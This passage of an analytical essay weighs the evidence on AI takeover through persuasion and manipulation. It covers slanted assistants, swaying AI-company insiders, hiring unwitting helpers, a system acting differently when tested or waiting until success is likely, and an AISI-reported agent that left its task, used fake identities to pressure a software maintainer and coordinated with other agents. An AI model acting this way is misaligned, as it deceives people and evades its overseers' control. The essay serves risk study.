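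If each post got 57 views, as the least successful of the six Fish Food tweets did, that would take about 760 posts of each version. A large swarm could publish them in an afternoon, but platforms look for hundreds of accounts posting the same text. If the agents varied the wording to avoid detection, they would learn less from each post. They would also be measuring what makes people react, which may not be what changes people's minds.

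A flood of AI-written posts could even make it harder for new fake accounts to reach people than it is now. Schroeder and colleagues predict that ranking algorithms and users would respond by relying more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would shift attention to celebrities, politicians and big brands.

A more capable system might do better than any of this suggests. Alex Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, imagines a superintelligence nudging people all over the internet, with each nudge tailored to one person's emotional triggers. Kastner believes that social media and disinformation already shape many people's opinions significantly, and infers that a much better optimised version could be very powerful. The election studies give little support to that belief, at least for foreign operations, and the experiments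 found little gain from personalised arguments. A superintelligence might still discover something that present models and campaigns have missed, but the argument for the danger would then depend on what a superintelligence could do, and existing disinformation would add little support.

Changed opinions would also have to turn into power. Someone willing to advance the system's goals would have to win office and keep advancing them after voters' opinions had drifted back, as most participants' opinions did in the experiments.

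### An assistant that people already consult

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues that it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a salesman at work. According to the essay, trusting the AI will be in the user's interest, and what matters is whether the user notices something wrong and cares enough to look into it. For example, someone who has had good advice from an assistant about a tax form and a skin rash has reason to believe its next answer, which may be about an election.

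Influence operators could not test this because they were only customers of the assistant. They came closest when they got chatbots to repeat their claims. Schroeder and colleagues treat the pro-Russian Pravda websites as a sign that operators are already trying to contaminate the text from which models learn, and warn that retraining could embed invented stories in a model. Outsiders who plant claims have had limited success so far, but a company that controlled the assistant, or a model with its own aims, could tilt every relevant answer.

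Such a system would need almost no effort to coordinate, because copies of one model would push people in the same direction without exchanging messages. The Chinese teams described in OpenAI's reports, by contrast, needed hundreds of staff and a lot of paperwork.

Staying unnoticed would be harder, because anyone can question a public assistant as often as they like. If it favoured one side in 55 per cent of answers instead of an even 50, an auditor would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the tilt with about 800 test questions. But the auditor would first need an agreed definition of a neutral answer, which is hard to reach in politics, and the assistant might behave differently if it recognised the test. Users can also ask a competitor's assistant, so a takeover by this route would need either one dominant assistant or several that lean the same way.

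None of the controlled experiments measured what happens when an assistant that people chose themselves and have used for months quietly favours one side. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence.

### A few well-placed people

Some takeover scenarios don't involve persuading the public. A participant in *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a system with Bostrom's level of social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another online essay, calls the leaders of AI companies the first and most obvious targets. They expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone else, are biased towards things they helped to create. On this view, the system would mostly tell them what they already hoped was true, which takes much less skill than Bostrom's definition requires.

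The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early argument of this kind in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People often told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers isolated it inside a computer, and he replied that "humans are not secure systems" and that a superintelligence would simply persuade someone to let it out. He staged role-plays, called the AI-Box Experiment, in which he played the AI and tried to talk another person into releasing him, and he counts this among the seemingly impossible things he has done. The result shows that a clever person can sometimes win such a game, but someone guarding a real AI would have much stronger reasons to refuse.

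Average effects from experiments are a poor guide to this route, because it depends on the rare person who complies. Suppose a system approached 50 employees and each had a 2 per cent chance of doing what it asked. The chance that at least one would comply is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. But nearly all of them would refuse, and if each of 49 refusers had a 5 per cent chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or about 92 per cent. The system would do better to choose its targets carefully, and better still if it were already the assistant those employees used at work, because its approaches would not look unusual.

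Influence operators, such as those behind VAGue Focus, have approached people privately, but the reports include little about how those approaches went. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI listed an operation called Silver Lining Playbook under "virtual targeting", separately from the covert influence operations.

The closest thing to a live test with an AI in charge happened by accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing AI agents on a cyber security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, one agent went outside the exercise and tried to get a harmful change accepted into a real, public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

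Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it seems to have done so to complete its task. Across 122 runs of the challenge, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

Unlike the messages in most influence operations, the agent's message reached its target, because a maintainer reads proposed changes as part of the job, but it did not convince the maintainer. One refusal is weak evidence about what other maintainers would do, and AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting on real people, and it found no resulting real-world harm.

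### Helpers who do not know whom they serve

Someone who takes a job needs to believe little more than that they will be paid. The same reading-group participant thought that plenty of money and only human-level manipulation would probably be enough to get researchers' help, and that a system might raise the money through business or hacking. Hiring people therefore requires less persuasive ability than the other routes do.

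Criminals already use AI to deceive people. OpenAI's June 2025 report included deceptive employment schemes and a probable task scam from Cambodia alongside influence operations. Among the influence operations, Dark Clark most closely resembles the takeover scenario because it used unwitting researchers in Latin America.

However, human operators ran that deception, and ChatGPT mainly drafted their internal reports. The case shows that deceived helpers are not hard to find, but not that an AI system could manage them for months, notice when one became suspicious, and pay them without a bank asking for the customer's identity.

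The researchers' task was also unlikely to raise suspicion, since interviewing experts and writing articles is ordinary work. A system seeking power would need helpers to run its computers, move its money or give it access to things it should not have, and people ask more questions about jobs like those. It could split a suspicious job into innocent-looking pieces, but somebody would still have to plan the pieces and put them together.

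### Whether an AI would fail where states fail

An AI system would face many of the obstacles that defeated human operators. It would have to distribute its messages, avoid detection and coordinate its efforts, and persuasiveness alone would not be enough for any of these. The scenario in TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, an unsigned web page, combines communication with social engineering and long-horizon planning. China had people to do all of these things, and OpenAI called the effort behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Yet almost nobody saw the posts that investigators found.

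The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader version of this objection in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom assumes that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power, as it did for humans. Davis pointed out that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to us as we are to mice, and Davis asked what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

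The strength of the objection depends on the obstacle. Distribution is a serious obstacle for a system that starts with new accounts, since platforms would delete them as they delete other influence operations' accounts, but it is no obstacle for an assistant with millions of users.

An AI system may be easier to detect than a human operator. The official who gave away the Chinese campaign put only some of its paperwork through ChatGPT, whereas a system running on its developer's computers would do all of its planning there, where the developer could read it. This would expose the system only if someone checked. The agents in AISI's test began acting out of bounds on 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. Staff then shut the tests down within about an hour. The developer could not read the planning of a copy running on private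 machines.

States also get more attempts than an AI system would. Doppelganger and A2Z both carried on after OpenAI banned their accounts. But a developer that caught its own system manipulating people could retrain it or turn it off. That risk should make a cautious system wait until it is confident of success, so a lack of attempts would not be very reassuring.

Coordination looks easier for AI. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Public messages are a poor way to conspire, but the agents came up with this unprompted, in an exercise that lasted a few days.

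Governments that can't find readers for their fake accounts have long managed to recruit foreign officials as spies, and they need only a few. Their failures on social media are therefore strong evidence that it's hard to sway the public through posts, but much weaker evidence that it's hard to win over well-placed people. Human recruiters, however, can usually meet their targets and offer them money or protection, and an AI system would have to find some way to do the same.

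## How far low reach should lower estimates of AI persuasion risk

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under its rival. Low reach is therefore evidence of weak persuasion only to the extent that the same operators would have gained more readers with a more persuasive AI. Bayes' rule gives how much low reach should change an estimate, based on how likely low reach is under each hypothesis. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

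### How much a failed operation shows

Suppose an operation's posts hardly spread beyond its own accounts. If AI persuasion is weak, that result has a probability of 0.95. If AI persuasion is strong but the operators have no distribution, the result is still likely, with a probability of 0.85, because even an excellent post usually goes nowhere from an account with forty followers. Someone who began by giving weak persuasion a 50 per cent chance should now believe in it only slightly more:

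(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

Now suppose the operators had good distribution, so that strong content would have failed to spread only 30 per cent of the time. The same failure would then raise the belief to 76 per cent:

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.76

Even that slightly overstates the case for the weak-persuasion explanation, since people sometimes share dull posts from popular accounts. If weak content posted by such accounts failed only 60 per cent of the time, the answer would be 67 per cent.

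Most of the operations in OpenAI's reports resemble the case with no distribution, and the six Fish Food tweets suggest that follower counts mattered far more than wording. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of weak persuasion by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. Twenty failures would multiply the odds by about 9.2 and raise belief in weak persuasion from 50 to 90 per cent, but only if each were independent evidence.

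That calculation wrongly treats each failure as an independent test. Suppose 0.85 means there is an 85 per cent chance that accounts without followers get nowhere whatever they post, and a 15 per cent chance that good posts spread anyway. The first failure then shows which is true, and the next nineteen add nothing. If 0.95 works the same way, twenty failures leave the belief at 53 per cent, the same as one failure would. The operators differed in language, skill and subject, which makes their failures partly independent, so the right figure is somewhere between 53 and 90 per cent. It is probably nearer 53, because nearly all of them relied on new accounts with no followers.

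Twenty failures are good evidence that the next operation of the same kind will also go unread. That forecast doesn't depend on why the operations failed, and it may be all that someone who runs a platform's defences needs.

For AI takeover by manipulation, persuading the public through posts is only one of four routes. Take someone who gives such a takeover a 1 per cent chance, and who assigns 0.4 points of that to public posts and 0.6 to assistants, well-placed individuals and hired helpers. If low reach halves the part about posts and takes a twentieth off the rest, the new estimate is:

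0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77 per cent

The estimate has fallen by about a quarter. If only 0.1 points of it had concerned posts, it would have fallen by about a tenth. So how far low reach should lower an estimate of this risk depends mostly on how much of the original worry was about posts.

### The case that the bottleneck will last

A sceptic can accept that chatbots persuade people in experiments and still expect little harm, because whatever kept these operations small will keep them small. Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest version of this argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the fear of AI flooding elections with falsehoods depends on three premises. AI must help producers of false content more than producers of reliable content, the false content must reach an audience and hold its attention, and the audience must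 then believe it. They grant the first premise for the sake of argument and call the second "the main bottleneck".

Voters at election time already receive more messages than they can take in, and making messages cheaper to produce doesn't give anyone more time to read them. Simon and Altay argue that there is also little unmet demand for falsehoods. They cite a review which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low and concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives to look for it. Before AI, simple methods such as putting a misleading caption on an old photograph already satisfied those people well enough.

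Trust limits influence too. Simon and Altay compare a low-quality video from an old smartphone, shared by the BBC, with a polished one from an ordinary social media user. The BBC's video will have far more impact because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve a video but does little for the reputation of whoever posts it.

Their strongest evidence comes from campaigns that reached many people. In one experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no effect on turnout or on how favourably people saw the candidates. These experiments are better evidence about persuasion than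 any takedown report, because exposure was certain and the setting was real. But they tested adverts, which cannot answer questions, in a contest where most voters had already made up their minds.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI cuts the cost of making misinformation but not the cost of distributing it. They say successful misinformation works on people who already agree with its message, need little convincing and sometimes share things they know to be false, while people who disagree are very hard to convince with any tool. The News Literacy Project found that misinformation about the 2024 American election used "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut video, seven times more often than AI-generated content.

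Counts like this are weak evidence of how well AI content spreads. Simon and Altay cite an Indian study of 2 million WhatsApp messages in which fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral messages, about 1 per cent, contained AI-generated content. AI therefore played a small part in what spread, but we can't tell whether AI content spread badly, because nobody knows what share of all the messages contained it. If that share was also about 1 per cent, AI content was as likely to go viral as anything else.

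Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the limits to last. They do not think better technology or more expert operators will make AI disinformation effective, because neither changes the reasons people want it. If they are right, the bottleneck protects the public from future models too.

Some parts of this protection look more durable than others. Attention will always be finite, but a persuader can still take more of it from rivals. Demand varies from place to place. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties have already saturated voters with messages. Simon and Altay allow that AI content could have more effect in data voids, where little other information circulates. Trust is the easiest protection to get around, because an operator can use a name people already trust instead of earning their trust.

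Another 2025 paper, also titled *Generative Propaganda* but separate from the DC Weekly study, disputes the explanation itself. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational damage. The paper contrasts this with accounts that stress quality, cost and distribution, including earlier work by Simon and by Kapoor and Narayanan. It treats social context as a separate bottleneck that affects whether content resonates and how far it travels. If concern for their reputations partly restrains these creators, it will do little to restrain covert operators, who work under false names.

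### Replies to the sceptics

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay in 2024, and Simon and Altay published in July 2025. Since then, chatbots have begun to distribute information themselves. In the surveys Simon and Altay cite, the share of people who used generative AI for news rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 7 per cent in 2025, and only 27 per cent trusted it for news and information about politics. By August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to find information about elections, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. A chatbot's answer doesn't have to compete for attention in a crowded feed, because the user has asked for it.

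Simon and Altay anticipated this reply. They compare a chatbot's wrong answer to a mistake by a friend or colleague, which people deal with every day without changing their politics. They point out that even romantic partners seldom change each other's politics. Couples share political views mostly because people choose partners who already agree with them.

Comparing an AI assistant to a friend leaves out that a slanted assistant shifts millions of people in the same direction, whereas friends' mistakes vary and roughly cancel out across a population. A shift too small to notice in any one person could still matter in a close vote.

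Simon and Altay also point out that no AI company had announced plans to let political parties send targeted messages through its chatbot. They cannot rule out a company slanting its own system, but they expect regulators and the public would react to "all but the subtlest attempts". In a takeover scenario, though, the subtle attempts are the main concern. People's limited attention protected them against Doppelganger, but it would not stop a slanted assistant, so protection depends on whether somebody is checking the assistant. Simon and Altay concede that people will probably trust chatbots more as they use them more and the answers become more accurate.

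Models have also become more persuasive. In mid-2025 Simon and Altay could reasonably write that language models were not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages. By 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues had found that chatbots beat former world-champion debaters, so that part of the sceptics' case is now weaker.

A related prediction is more contested. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would transform society slowly, over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology*, an online reply from about a year later, calls that prediction baseless and already on its way to being falsified. It cites the experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details, out-argued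 human opponents. It also mentions suicides linked to chatbots and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, perhaps encouraged by a companion chatbot.

None of this evidence fully tests the prediction. The human opponents in the debate experiment were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders, and nobody had to act against their interests. The deaths and the assassination attempt don't show that a chatbot was more persuasive than a trained person would have been, or even that it caused what happened. Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment comes closer because participants gave up real money, but they had at most £1 to give, and many people would say that giving to charity is not against their interests. The prediction looks doubtful for small sacrifices, and no one has tested it on large ones.

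An influence operation's impact is the product of exposure, attention and persuasive effect, and a better model improves only persuasive effect. Operators had better models in 2025 than in 2024, but most operators still went unread.

The breakouts of 2026 are weaker evidence about AI persuasion than their ratings suggest. ChatGPT wrote only a small part of what Dark Clark published, and the forged emails that started the Bandera hoax would have worked about as well without a persuasive model. If a breakout like that has a 10 per cent chance of happening when AI persuasion is weak and an 11 per cent chance when it is strong, seeing one lowers the probability that AI persuasion is weak from 50 to 48 per cent. Bogus Bylines could be stronger evidence, because its operators used ChatGPT on the articles and on at least one email to an editor. If a persuasive model doubled their chance of getting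 published from 10 to 20 per cent, their success would lower the same probability from 50 to 33 per cent. Nobody has measured how much a persuasive model improves the chance of getting published, so the true figure could be near 48 per cent or near 33.

The breakouts are much stronger evidence against the idea that the difficulty of distribution is a lasting protection. Simon and Altay argue that reputation keeps trusted outlets honest, since for most of them being caught using AI to mislead readers "would be a death sentence". But this strong incentive not to lie does much less to protect outlets from being deceived. The outlets that published the Iranian articles apparently did not know who had written them, and the operators never had to build trust in a new account.

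The rest of the sceptics' case has held up better. No one has shown that any of these operations changed many people's opinions. Simon and Altay concluded that the evidence ruled out strong, measurable effects of AI on the 2024 elections but not subtler ones. The results of 2026 support the same conclusion.

### Warning or false reassurance

People who take low reach as reassurance assume that the next operations will resemble the last ones. In May 2024, none of OpenAI's five operations had risen above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. A standard rule for small samples adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, which would have put the chance that the next operation would do better at:

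(0 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 14 per cent

In 2026, OpenAI placed at least six operations above Category Two, four of them in Category Four or Five. The company chooses which cases to publish, so the share of all operations above Category Two may be lower. But the rule also assumes that new operations resemble earlier ones, and by then some operators had moved beyond posting from new accounts.

Someone could have used the same record in May 2024 to predict that foreign operations would not swing that year's American presidential election. As far as anyone can tell, that prediction would have been right, even though low reach turned out to be a poor guide to later reach.

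Failed operations can also show what operators want to do before they are good at it, which gives platforms, newspapers and governments time to prepare. The Chinese plan against Sanae Takaichi got almost no views, but it showed that an organisation with hundreds of staff was experimenting with AI. An editor who had read about Dr Manuel Godsin in February 2026 would have had good reason to check the next unknown expert who offered a column.

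Warnings have a poor record in this field, though. Kapoor and Narayanan list several that did not come true. In 2019 OpenAI held back the most capable versions of its GPT-2 model partly because of fears about misinformation, and in 2023 the release of Meta's LLaMA model brought similar predictions. A 1912 bill in the US Congress, which died in the Senate, would have made it a crime to edit a photograph of someone without that person's consent. Simon and Altay also think alarm draws attention away from older threats to elections, such as stopping people from voting and intimidating election officials.

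*AI is not normal technology* objects that if past false alarms were enough to dismiss a new one, nobody could ever predict a change larger than those that had already happened. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that this alarm is correct. The essay also argues that a disaster on this scale deserves attention even if it is unlikely, because the harm would be so great. That justifies studying the risk, but it is a poor way to estimate it, because multiplying a large enough harm by even a tiny probability gives an alarming result.

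Low reach should lower estimates of a danger only if takedown reports would look different shortly before that danger became real. If a foreign state were about to sway voters with fake accounts, the reports should first show more real followers, more breakouts and more material passed on by strangers. The absence of these signs is therefore reassuring, and the higher ratings of 2026 are a mild warning. But the reports would look much the same whether or not an assistant quietly favoured one side, because they describe outsiders who misused the assistant. Low reach should therefore not change estimates of that danger.

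### How institutions judged the risk

While this evidence was coming in, AI developers had to decide whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and when it must add safeguards. In an early beta version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". It removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025.

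OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five tests that a risk must pass before the company tracks it. The path to harm must be plausible, and the company must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be impossible to cause in the same way with tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

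OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they failed. Difficulty of measurement is very unlikely to be the reason, because researchers test persuasion on thousands of people at a time. Severity is a more likely reason, since a manipulated election may kill no one and its economic cost is hard to calculate. Persuasion may also have failed because propaganda existed long before 2021 and voters can change their minds again. But a takeover by manipulation would be severe and perhaps irreversible, so to exclude it OpenAI would have to judge that there is no plausible path to it, or that the path depends on abilities it tracks under other headings.

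OpenAI did not list the low reach of influence operations among its reasons for the decision. It even wrote in a footnote that new kinds of risk may require safeguards against harms that have never happened. The decision is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI thought its models were unpersuasive. The company said that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for a technical standard that records where content came from and for state laws on the same subject.

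According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The takedown reports thus became part of what replaced the tracking. They can expose customers who misuse ChatGPT, but not a model that manipulates people for its own ends. OpenAI said it would still study part of that problem under other names. It would examine whether models could act for long periods without human direction, including by deceiving people to get access when necessary, and whether they could undermine their safeguards.

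Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. He called AI's persuasive abilities in politics "still a contested issue". An online commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was much more critical. It objected that OpenAI had also left persuasion off its list of research categories, which cover abilities the company wants to study but doesn't yet track. The commentary had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the original framework's best features, and said other developers' frameworks lacked it.

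Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new "critical capability level", the company's term for a threshold at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company said it added the level to build on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

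The definition covers changes "over the course of interactions with the model", so it applies to conversations and hardly at all to the posts that most influence operations relied on. It also concerns misuse by people. Flynn and colleagues dealt separately with models that might resist their operators' attempts to direct or shut them down, and linked that danger to AI research abilities, not to manipulation. A system that manipulated people to gain power would fall partly under each category.

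OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions, but neither relied on how influence operations had performed. OpenAI asked whether persuasion could cause harm of a particular size and kind, while Google DeepMind set a threshold for what a model could do to the people talking to it. Low reach provides little evidence on either question.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group of experts, did not have to choose a threshold because it considered laboratory studies separately from real-world evidence. AI systems changed people's beliefs in the laboratory studies, but the report found limited evidence about their effects in the real world.

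Google DeepMind has since kept the category, but in March 2026 it called the threshold "exploratory" and described a study whose design could inform it (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to have no AI, an AI explicitly told to steer them, or an AI given no such instruction. Afterwards, the researchers measured participants' attitudes again, gave them a chance to act on their views and told them what the study had been about. The study was meant to capture both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries.

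*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* analyzes the version of the framework published in April 2026, which still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That version also added lower warning levels in some domains so that the company could spot less extreme risks sooner.
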